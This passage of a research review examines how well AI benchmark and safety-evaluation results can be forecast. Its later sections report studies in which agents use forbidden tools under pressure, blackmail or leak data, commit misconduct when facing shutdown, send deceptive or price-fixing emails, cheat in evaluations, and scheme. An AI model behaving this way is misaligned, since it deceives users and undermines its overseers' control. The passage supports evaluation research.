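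Predictors might handle novel tasks better if items were described by what they demand, since demands may carry over to new tests better than wording does. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines 18 dimensions of demand, with a written rubric for each level, and a further scale for how hard an item is to get right by guessing. An evaluator can use a model's results on rated items to build an ability profile on the same scales, then use that profile to estimate the model's chances on a new item. But some combinations of demands are rare in the paper's items, so predicting performance on a hacking task with an uncommon combination would still require extrapolation, even if each demand were familiar on its own. For a misbehaviour evaluation, the assessor would also need features that describe the model's propensities.

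### When the target is stronger than the models used for fitting

Most of these accuracy figures come from tests in which the target resembles the models used for fitting. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how well prediction works when the target differs from those models. They used 19 benchmarks to compare 11 methods of estimating a model's full score from a few items. Each method had the source models' results on every item, but each target model's results on only 50 items.

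In one experiment, the source and target models were random samples from the same pool, so the predictions were mostly interpolations. In another, the sources were the weakest half of the models and the targets were the top 30%. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method, with 50 items | Sources and targets alike | Targets stronger than sources |
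|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Low-rank matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response theory with weighted clusters | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Weighted estimator (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the models were alike, careful selection of items mattered little. A regression from answers on randomly drawn items to full scores, fitted on the source models, reduced the error by 37% on average across the benchmarks, more than the method based on item response theory did. Keeping the best of 10,000 random samples increased the reduction only to 42%.

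With stronger targets and 50 items, the same regression had an error of 13.6 points, about three times the 4.6 points of the plain average it was supposed to improve. Using 200 items reduced the regression's error only to 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0.

As a simplified example, suppose the source models average 40%. Because small samples are noisy, the regression moves each new result three-tenths of the way towards that average. A typical model that passes 44% of the sample gets an estimate of 42.8%, which is usually closer to its true score than the raw result. A much stronger model that passes 90% gets an estimate of 75%. If its true score is 90%, the signed error is +15 points.

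Hard items make this worse. If no source model solved an item, its results never varied, so the regression gives it no weight. Solving that item then doesn't raise a strong model's predicted score, although such items are the clearest sign that the model is stronger than its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction. Both mechanisms would make the estimates too low, which is the more harmful kind of error when the capability is dangerous.

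Models with equal scores can succeed on different items, so the target's strength isn't the only issue. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how similar each target was to the sources. They compared how often two models both succeed or both fail on an item with how often this would happen by chance. Two models that each score 80% would match on 68% of items by chance. If they match on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. For nearly all the methods except the plain average, less similar targets tended to have larger errors.

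### A weighted estimator that tolerates a bad predictor

The one method that still beat the plain average with stronger targets was augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics. (The "propensity" in the name has nothing to do with a model's tendency to misbehave.) The evaluator runs *n* of the *N* items at random and fits a regression that predicts the target's success on each item from the source models' results on it. The estimate is

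average result on the sample + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*) × (average prediction on the other items − average prediction on the sample).

Suppose a test has 2,000 items and the target passes 30% of a random 100. The regression predicts an average of 28% for those 100 items and 24% for the other 1,900, which suggests the sample was about four points easier than the rest. The estimate is therefore 30 + 0.95 × (24 − 28) = 26.2%.

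The method is robust because it uses only the difference between the two average predictions. If the regression is 15 points too low on every item, the error cancels out. If the predictions are useless, the estimate is roughly the plain average. This also limits the gain. When the sample is a small part of the test, the variance falls by at most about *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between predicted and actual results on the items. With *ρ* = 0.5, the variance falls by at most about a quarter and the standard error by about 13%.

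Zhang and colleagues found something close to this. With stronger target models and 50 items, the estimator reduced the average error by 12.6% and beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 items, it reduced the error by only 2.3%. They conclude that running more random items can be a competitive alternative to the more sophisticated methods. They also say that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, but their own results for similar models don't quite support this. The average error for those models was 3.3 points with a plain average of 100 items and 2.9 points with regression on 50 items.

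### Whether BenchPress's time-ordered test answers the objection

Low-rank matrix completion is the method most like BenchPress in Zhang and colleagues' study, and its error rose from 3.7 to 14.9 points when the targets were stronger. The figure doesn't transfer directly to BenchPress, because the method completes a table of individual items, whereas BenchPress works with whole benchmark scores. Still, a developer with a record-breaking model has reason to ask whether BenchPress's error would also rise.

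The test on 27 later models answers this only in part. It stops BenchPress from using information from the future, but a later model isn't necessarily a stronger one. The 27 include GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, the smallest versions in their families. With five known scores, the median error was 2.9 points for GPT-5 nano, 4.7 for GPT-5, 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.2 for DeepSeek-R1. With only one known score, the error for GPT-5 was 14.0 points. These errors are absolute, so they don't show how often BenchPress underestimated a model that was stronger than its predecessors.

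However, Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a harder test than predicting scores for most real releases. It leaves out the models between the weakest half and the top 30%, whereas a developer testing a new model usually has results for one only slightly weaker. BenchPress benefits from such results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their models better from the middle third than from the oldest. They acknowledge that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model with no close neighbour in the table, and they treat predicting a stronger model's scores from weaker models alone as outside its scope.

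A more direct test would order the models by strength instead of date, fit BenchPress on the weaker ones, predict the scores of the strongest, and report signed errors. Until someone does this, an error of 4.83 points is a reasonable expectation for a new model that resembles recent ones, but probably optimistic for one that clearly surpasses them.

### How many of the predicted benchmarks are safety tests

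Only one of BenchPress's 133 benchmarks, a safety score from the OLMES collection, is labelled as a safety test. Another, CyberGym, measures a dangerous capability, though the table lists it under agent tasks. Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix* describes CyberGym as a test in which an agent gets the description of a known software vulnerability and the unpatched code, and must produce an attack that works on that code but not on the patched version. A few others measure behaviour, such as how often a model makes up facts or objects to a nonsensical question. Most of the scores come from mathematics, coding, agent and knowledge tests, so the median error of 4.6 points describes predictions on those tests.

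The safety score is also the least correlated with the other scores in the table. A typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match. The safety score's closest match is HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and the correlation of 0.62 accounts for less than 40% of the variation. One safety score can't show that safety scores in general are hard to predict, but it gives no reason to assume they are as easy to predict as mathematics scores.

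Many dangerous-capability tests wouldn't be in such a table, because BenchPress drops any benchmark with fewer than eight scored models. Lowering that limit would let in misleading correlations. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, a test of professional work and a test of web search have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have taken both. All five are frontier models, and the strongest overall tends to lead on both tests. They warn that with so few models, nearly any two benchmarks will appear to match. In an experiment on 23 well-covered benchmarks, the median error fell from 5.8 points to 4.7 as the number of known model scores on the benchmark rose from five to 20. A confidential biology test that a developer has run on three of its own models falls below even the low end of that range.

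An evaluator in this position will usually do better to run a random sample of the dangerous-capability test than to predict the result from other benchmarks. The sample's plain average needs no past models, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the target resembles them. If a few past models have item-by-item results, the weighted estimator may make the estimate slightly more accurate. At the $10 per run that AISI paid in its hacking study, 200 tasks would cost about $2,000. For a model that would pass 10% of the whole test, the standard error would be about 2.1 percentage points.

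## Predicting a large model from smaller and earlier ones

Running a sample of a test requires a finished model, so a developer who wants to predict what a model will be able to do before paying to train it has to use other models. The developer can train a series of small models by the same recipe (the same kind of data, architecture and training method) and extend the trend in their scores to the size of the target model. Alternatively, the developer can extend the trend in scores from earlier releases, which usually come from several companies with different recipes.

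Same-recipe forecasts work very well for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of ordinary text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as the developer adds training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) from small models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

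Test scores are less predictable. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple laws when researchers control the training recipe, but sudden gains, noisy scores and mixed training methods frequently break those laws in realistic settings. Models trained with similar compute can also score very differently because of post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A trend fitted to released models reflects all these differences.

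### The two-step forecast

Forecasters who use earlier releases often work in two steps. They fit a straight line that relates a general measure of ability to the release date or to the logarithm of training compute. Then they fit an S-shaped curve that relates ability to the test score:

ability = *a* + *b* × (release date or log compute)

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(ability − *m*)))

Here *m* is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and *k* sets the steepness of the curve. The extra step helps because many models have a general ability rating but only a few have been run on the expensive test, so forecasters have more data for the line than for the curve.

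On this curve, the same error in ability can produce very different errors in score. Suppose ability is measured on a scale like chess ratings, with *m* equal to 1,300 and *k* equal to 1/50. The table shows the effect of misjudging a model's ability by 50 points.

| Predicted ability | Predicted score | Score if the model is 50 points weaker | Score if it is 50 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
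| 1,100 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 1,200 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 1,300 | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 1,500 | 98% | 95% | 99% |

For small errors, the error in score is about *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*) times the error in ability, where *s* is the predicted score as a fraction. The error in score is largest when the predicted score is 50%, where a model 50 rating points stronger than predicted scores 23 percentage points above the forecast. At a forecast of 12%, the same 50-point error in ability puts the score 15 percentage points above the forecast if the model is stronger than predicted, but only 7 below if it is weaker. Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities tend to start low, so under-predictions tend to be larger than over-predictions. If the best models gain 100 rating points a year, underestimating a model's ability by 50 points is equivalent to the model arriving six months early.

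### Six forecasting methods compared

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation group Apollo and the research programme MATS, tests this approach against alternatives. It predicts scores from release date or compute, either directly or through one of two measures of ability. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

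They used 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method on the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored (or, for compute, those that no model trained with less compute had outscored). The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

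| Ability measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct prediction) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

PC-1 with release date did best, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their actual forecasts because almost all frontier models have an Elo rating and many lack the benchmark scores. The ranking of methods is uncertain because it is based on few frontier models. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

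A forecast based on release date predicts the best score any model will have reached by that date. It is much less useful for predicting a particular model's score, since a newer model isn't always stronger. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, including those behind the frontier, the error was 14.6 points using release date and 6.8 using PC-1. Developers should therefore treat the frontier trend as a forecast for the field and adjust it for what they know about their own model.

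### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three agent tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts.

The low-elicitation forecasts on the software and hacking tests were based on results from one simple scaffold, with limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecasts also used the best public results, often from scaffolds that other groups had tuned for the test. Tuning makes a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. RE-Bench had no public results with strong elicitation, so it has only a low-elicitation forecast,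 based on METR's runs.

The research group Epoch AI later reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast scores on the same tests. For the review, it compiled the best scores reported by the end of 2025.

| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Median human forecast | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
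| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecasts are the fair ones to compare with the best reported scores. They were 6 points too high on the software test and 16 points too low on the hacking test, Cybench, which measures the more dangerous capability. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had yet put much effort into eliciting Cybench performance. The "high" forecast for Cybench was therefore based on rather little elicitation and could not account for people trying harder later.

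On RE-Bench, the best score beat the forecast by 0.40. Part of that gap comes from comparing a low-elicitation forecast with the best result, and the reported score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts on this test around December 2026, about a year later than they did. Their 95% interval contained the right date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much help to a developer in planning.

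The curves did about as well as people on the software and hacking tests and clearly worse on RE-Bench. Epoch AI suggests that the people who underestimated Cybench scores neglected existing trends and overrated the companies' reluctance to publish high hacking scores. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the curves almost entirely to models from before companies trained models to reason at length, and warned that this change could make the forecasts too low. Three tests are too few to establish a typical error, but on one of them a forecast made less than a year ahead missed by 16 points.

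### Why abrupt gains defeat simple curves

Both routes depend on scores that have already begun to rise. While every model scores near zero, a curve that stays flat for years fits the data about as well as one that is about to rise steeply. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) gives an extreme example. It fits an S-curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

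That error was a false alarm, but a forecast based on flat scores can also miss a later gain. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the problem as a structural break, in which the function that fits one part of the curve doesn't apply to the rest. More data from before the break won't show how scores change after it.

Researchers call such gains emergent capabilities and disagree about their cause. Schaeffer et al. (2023) argued that many of them come from how answers are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. If its success rate per step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model has improved steadily, but the all-or-nothing score hides the early progress.

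A year later, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a related loss of information in multiple-choice tests. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of all the listed answers, only about 40% of the questions had such a strong correlation. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

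Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because the probabilities of particular wrong answers fluctuate as models grow. A small model might assign a probability of 20% to the correct answer and 15% to the most likely wrong one, and get the question right. A larger model might assign them 30% and 35% and get it wrong, although its probability for the correct answer is higher. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

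Changing the metric is only a partial remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score, which uses probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks, didn't restore the link with compute. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports abrupt gains on two benchmarks even with a probability-based metric. A smooth measure of partial progress may be easy to forecast, but an evaluator of hacking ability wants to know whether the attack works, and so still has to convert that measure into a success rate.

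### Getting information from models that still fail

Snell and colleagues tried to predict abrupt gains by fine-tuning small models, or training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model begins to score above chance at a lower level of general ability than an ordinary one, and more examples lower that level further. If researchers measure how the level changes with the number of examples, they can estimate where it would be for a model without fine-tuning.

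They described the score by

score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0),

where *L* is the model's loss. The score stays at *B* until the loss falls below *E*, then rises in a straight line. They let *E* depend on the number of fine-tuning examples *D* through *E* = *C* + *k*(log *D*)^*α*, fitted this to many small fine-tuned models, and set *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula on unfinished versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method could predict where gains would begin up to 4.3 times further ahead in training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on two language tests. They contrast this with the 1,000-fold range that OpenAI reported for capabilities already above chance. They also suspect that fine-tuning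 may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills. Their method was designed to predict when a score starts to rise, but a safety threshold usually depends on how high the score goes.

Van Adrichem and colleagues have since extended the range considerably. They make the test easier by giving hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden, instead of training the small models further. Models that fail the original test then get some answers right. Testing with many levels of hint produces a curve even when the results without hints are flat.

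The method assumes that hints and model size trade off at a fixed rate. Suppose a half-complete solution helps a model as much as ten times more training compute would. A small model's score with that hint then estimates the score of a model with ten times the compute and no hint. Van Adrichem and colleagues model the score as one S-curve in *β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃, where *C* is the logarithm of compute or of the number of parameters and *H* is the hint level, and they also fit the curve's upper and lower limits. To forecast a large model's score without hints, they enter its *C* and set *H* to zero.

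Their best test used Delphi, an open series of models built for this kind of study. They fitted the curve on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and forecast the GSM8K score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times more. The forecast was within 3 points of the real score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. For this forecast, the hint came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each token. Across all the model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the Qwen2.5 case, the error fell from 88 points to 3.

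The 4.3-point error may not carry over to a safety test. Only Delphi was a true series with one recipe, and its low error depended on training several copies of the small models with different random starting points. With one copy at each level of compute, the average error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. Van Adrichem and colleagues' main comparison also excludes families that scored zero throughout, so it doesn't show how often the method would forecast a gain that never comes.

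They didn't try hints on safety evaluations. For agent tasks, they suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the model finish. This might suit a hacking test if the evaluator has a solution, but it can't be used on a task that nobody has solved.

### When a small model is a valid stand-in

Some small models can predict large ones without hints if researchers choose the right measure. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) used a model with 1 billion parameters to predict the reasoning scores of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The small model's own accuracy was a poor predictor, and on one mathematics test it fell as training continued.

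They therefore took a frontier model's written reasoning for each problem and measured how well the small model predicted its tokens. They gave more weight to tokens the frontier model was confident about, because these tend to matter to the argument, while the others are often formatting. They then fitted a curve to predict the large model's score from this measure. The average error over six benchmarks was 1.4 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for the 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 3.7 and 19.8 when they used the small model's accuracy instead.

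These errors come from an easier problem than predicting a model that has not been trained yet. Koh and colleagues compared the small and large models at 15 stages of training, hid a fifth of the stages at a time and predicted those from the rest, so the curve was fitted to the large model's own scores at other stages. In a harder test, they fitted the curve on models trained on one dataset and used it to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. On four benchmarks, the error was at most 1.4 points. On the fifth, a test of common sense, the curve predicted 54.3% and the real score was 44.6%.

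Small models can also mislead because of how researchers train them. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used small models to rank 23 training datasets, then compared the ranking with that of larger models whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. The correlation between the rankings was below 0.75 when the small models were trained with standard learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, and above 0.92 when the rates were much lower. In one case, a slight change in the learning rate reversed which of two datasets looked better.

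A developer who used small models in the same way to find which dataset produces less hacking skill could choose the wrong one because of a training setting. Lower learning rates may help, but Wang and colleagues' largest models had only 1 billion parameters. Small models trained this way also predict only the ranking of the datasets, not the larger model's score.

König and colleagues argue that no number of small models can establish that a trend continues at a larger scale, so someone has to run a larger model to check. Researchers could measure the accuracy of hints and of Koh and colleagues' method only because they had the larger models' scores to compare with.

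Before training the target model, a developer can test the method by hiding the scores of its largest existing model and predicting them from those of the smaller ones. A large error would be good reason to distrust the method. If the error were small, that would support the method over that range of sizes, but the developer would still be assuming that it extends to the target model. That assumption is weaker if the training recipe changes, because scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same in several studies cited by König and colleagues.

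### Scaling laws for safety probes

Some of the most regular trends concern safety probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and flag things such as harmful requests. Each new model needs its own probe, and the developer doesn't know in advance how well it will work. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The probes targeted false statements, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmful instructions hidden in data.

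Wu and Wei define a probe's error *E* as the chance that it rates a random harmless example as more suspicious than a random harmful one. Guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the number of parameters *N*, in billions:

*E*(*N*) = *A* × *N*^(−*α*)

For false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, *A* is 0.15 and *α* is 0.22, so doubling the size of the model lowers the floor by about 14%. With only *D* labels, the error is higher:

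*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B*/(*B* + *D*√*N*)

Here *B* is 3,400. A model with 7 billion parameters has a floor of about 0.10, and with 10,000 labels the formula gives an error of about 0.14. The √*N* means larger models need fewer labels to approach their floor.

Wu and Wei then fitted the laws on the smallest models in a family, using at least three, and predicted the probe error for the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the real error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. The baseline, a straight line through the two largest fitted models, was within 0.02 in 54% of cases. Predictions were more accurate when the laws were fitted on more sizes. In the Qwen2.5 family, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 with three sizes, and 10 of 12 were with six.

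An error of 0.02 is small compared with the weakest Qwen2.5 model's probe error of 0.18 for false statements, but it is over a third of the strongest model's 0.056. The constants also vary between families. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3, so a developer needs several sizes of its own model to use the law. Wu and Wei tested only base models (those without post-training) of at most 72 billion parameters, and predicted just one size ahead. A safety team can use their laws to plan how many labels to collect for a monitor, but not to predict how often the model itself will misbehave.

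## Whether misbehaviour can be predicted from capability or model family

A developer who wants to forecast how often a new model will misbehave may already have the model's scores on ordinary capability benchmarks and the misbehaviour rates of other sizes and versions in the same family. If either predicted the new model's misbehaviour rate well, the developer could avoid most of the work of a misbehaviour evaluation.

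### General capability as a predictor

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) compared misbehaviour with capability in 12 models. Each scenario gives an agent a task and two tools for completing it. The safe tool always returns an error. The other tool works, but the instructions forbid it and explain the harm it would do. Until the agent uses the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly insistent messages about, for example, deadlines or money. The misbehaviour rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent ever uses the forbidden tool.

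The rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both among the strongest models of their time. The correlation between the rates and the models' Elo ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) had a magnitude of only about 0.10, so the ratings account for about 1% of the variation. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, positive or negative.

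In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared capability with three outcomes across a larger panel of models. They measured capability by combining each model's scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The first outcome was success on 40 customer-service tasks. The second was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third was how safely it responded to 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks. The table gives each outcome's rank correlation with capability, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them. Rank correlations run from −1 to +1 and depend only on the order of the models.

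| Outcome | Models from 2024–25 | Enlarged panel |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | not measured again |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models; −0.85 to +0.09) | −0.16 (40 models; −0.54 to +0.22) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models; +0.03 to +0.60) |

Higher scores are safer on both safety scales, so the correlation of −0.44 means that more capable models tended to blackmail and leak more often. The interval includes zero, so the true correlation could be zero. But the correlation for task success was clearly different, with a gap of 1.00 (interval 0.49 to 1.48) across the 20 models with both results.

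The enlarged panel added newer models. Among the 19 of these with blackmail and leaking results, the correlation was +0.07. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether newer models really differ or the first panel was unusual, because the interval for the change also includes zero.

Even if the true correlation is −0.44, it would help a forecaster very little. The blackmail and leaking scores in the enlarged panel had a standard deviation of 26 points. If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one, knowing a model's capability would reduce the uncertainty about its score to about 23 points. Among three models with about the same capability score, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

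A very different setting gave a similar result. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and emailed one another, in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. Across 12 models, this rate had a rank correlation of −0.07 with the profit each model made when it ran a business without competitors. About 65% of the misaligned emails were false factual claims, many of which may have been mistakes, so the rate measures carelessness as well as dishonesty.

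A safety score can also rise with capability because of how researchers calculate it. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, gave models robot-planning tasks with an unstated danger, such as putting down a knife near a child. Among 18 open models, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share of plans that avoided the danger, workable or not, ranged only from 38% to 57%. The share that were both workable and safe was close to the product of these two shares, so a score based on it would rise with planning ability even if models got no better at avoiding danger.

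Suppose one model makes workable plans 20% of the time and avoids danger 45% of the time, and a stronger one manages 90% and 50%. Their shares of workable, safe plans are 9% and 45%, so the stronger model looks five times as safe. But its share of workable, dangerous plans is also higher, at 45% compared with 11%. The robot tasks test whether a model notices danger, not whether it is willing to cause harm, but the arithmetic applies to both. For example, the AgentHarm benchmark, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well through incompetence.

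### Siblings and predecessors

The sibling forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as its relative. Results from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, show that this forecast can be far off. They ran ten models through 35 workplace scenarios, 25 times each. In each scenario, the agent is doing routine tasks when it comes across a threat to itself or its goals, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to respond with misconduct. Another model grades whether it does. The table uses one model's misconduct rate as the forecast for a larger or later model and gives the signed error in percentage points.

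| Model used as the forecast | Its rate | Target model | Real rate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | −8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | −6.8 |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the smaller models misbehaved more, so a developer who tested only those would have overestimated misbehaviour in the larger ones. In the Gemini pair, the larger model misbehaved more, so testing only the smaller one would have underestimated the risk. Errors that are small in percentage points can still be large in proportion, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour, for example, was 35 times its successor's.

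The differences between models in the same family also depend on the test conditions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the threat from the scenarios and left only the opportunity, GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved in 18.1% of runs and the full model in 8.9%. The gap grew from 1.8 percentage points to 9.2.

PropensityBench has a more extreme case. Without any pressure messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 36.5%, so using the older model's rate to predict the newer model's would have given a figure 33 points too low. By the end of the pressure messages, the rates were 77.8% and 68.0%, and the same method would have given a figure 10 points too high. A developer therefore can't measure the gap between two models in the same family once and reuse it as a correction in other tests.

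Two OpenAI models were even further apart. By the end of the pressure messages, o3 had used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and GPT-4o in 46.1%, so predicting either rate from the other would have given an error of about 36 points. The models belong to different lines, which makes this prediction harder than one between two sizes of the same release.

Comparing rates from different evaluators is even riskier. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. If one sibling model's rate came from a stricter monitor than the other's, the monitors would account for part of the apparent difference.

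### How much the family name tells

Li and colleagues grouped 12 models by developer (five from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and four from Google) and found that rates of misaligned emails varied more within families than between them. The families' average rates were 15.2%, 11.2% and 11.9% respectively, with a standard deviation of 2.17 percentage points. Within families, the standard deviation averaged 10.04 points.

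That ratio somewhat overstates the case against a family effect. An average over about four models varies less than a single model, so even if family had no effect, family averages would have a standard deviation of around 5 points. The observed standard deviation is lower, at 2.17 points, so the data show no sign of a family effect, but three families are too few to rule one out. Some of the variation within families is also noise. One model sent only 21 emails, so if its true rate were 12.6%, its measured rate would have a standard error of about 7 points.

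Model family was more informative in other tests. In PropensityBench, all three Gemini models had rates between 68% and 79%, while the four OpenAI models ranged from 10.5% to 46.1%. In the AM-Bench scenarios, both Gemini models were above 50% and all six models from OpenAI and Anthropic were below 20%. Wang and colleagues also found differences between developers after adjusting for capability. Among developers with at least three models, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and over half of the remaining variation in resisting jailbreaks, on their measure of effect size.

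A developer can use a sibling model's record to distinguish a family that misbehaves in most runs from one that rarely does. But rates within a family can differ widely, so deciding whether a particular model's rate is above or below 20% requires a more precise figure. Direct testing provides one with fairly few runs. If a model cheats in 8% of runs, 100 independent runs chosen at random give an estimate with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

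In some model families, safety consistently rises or falls with capability. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to be better both at avoiding blackmail and leaks and at resisting jailbreaks, with rank correlations between +0.59 and +0.71. More capable models from Google, Meta and Mistral tended to be worse at both. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, capability had a correlation of −0.90 with avoiding blackmail and leaks but +0.80 with resisting jailbreaks. A developer could use the trend in its own family, but these correlations are based on four to eight models per developer.

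Wang and colleagues found that correlations across as few as seven models can be misleading. Among their first seven models, those that scored well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records of agents' actions, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

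### Tests of precursor skills

An evaluator could test the particular skills that a kind of misbehaviour requires, rather than general capability. Scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users, seems to require the model to reason about its own situation and about what other people know. A model that lacks these skills should be unable to scheme well, so a low score on them ought to be reassuring.

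Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) tests that reasoning. In May 2024, Apollo built precursor tests of both skills. In one, the agent must write an email containing a certain word and notice that a filter is blocking it. In another, it must order supplies for a user's gender-reveal party without revealing the baby's sex to the user. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which an agent discovers that its assigned goal conflicts with its developers' or users' aims and may respond with deception or sabotage. Both sets had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

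Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each test and recorded the success rates, then checked the precursors in three ways:

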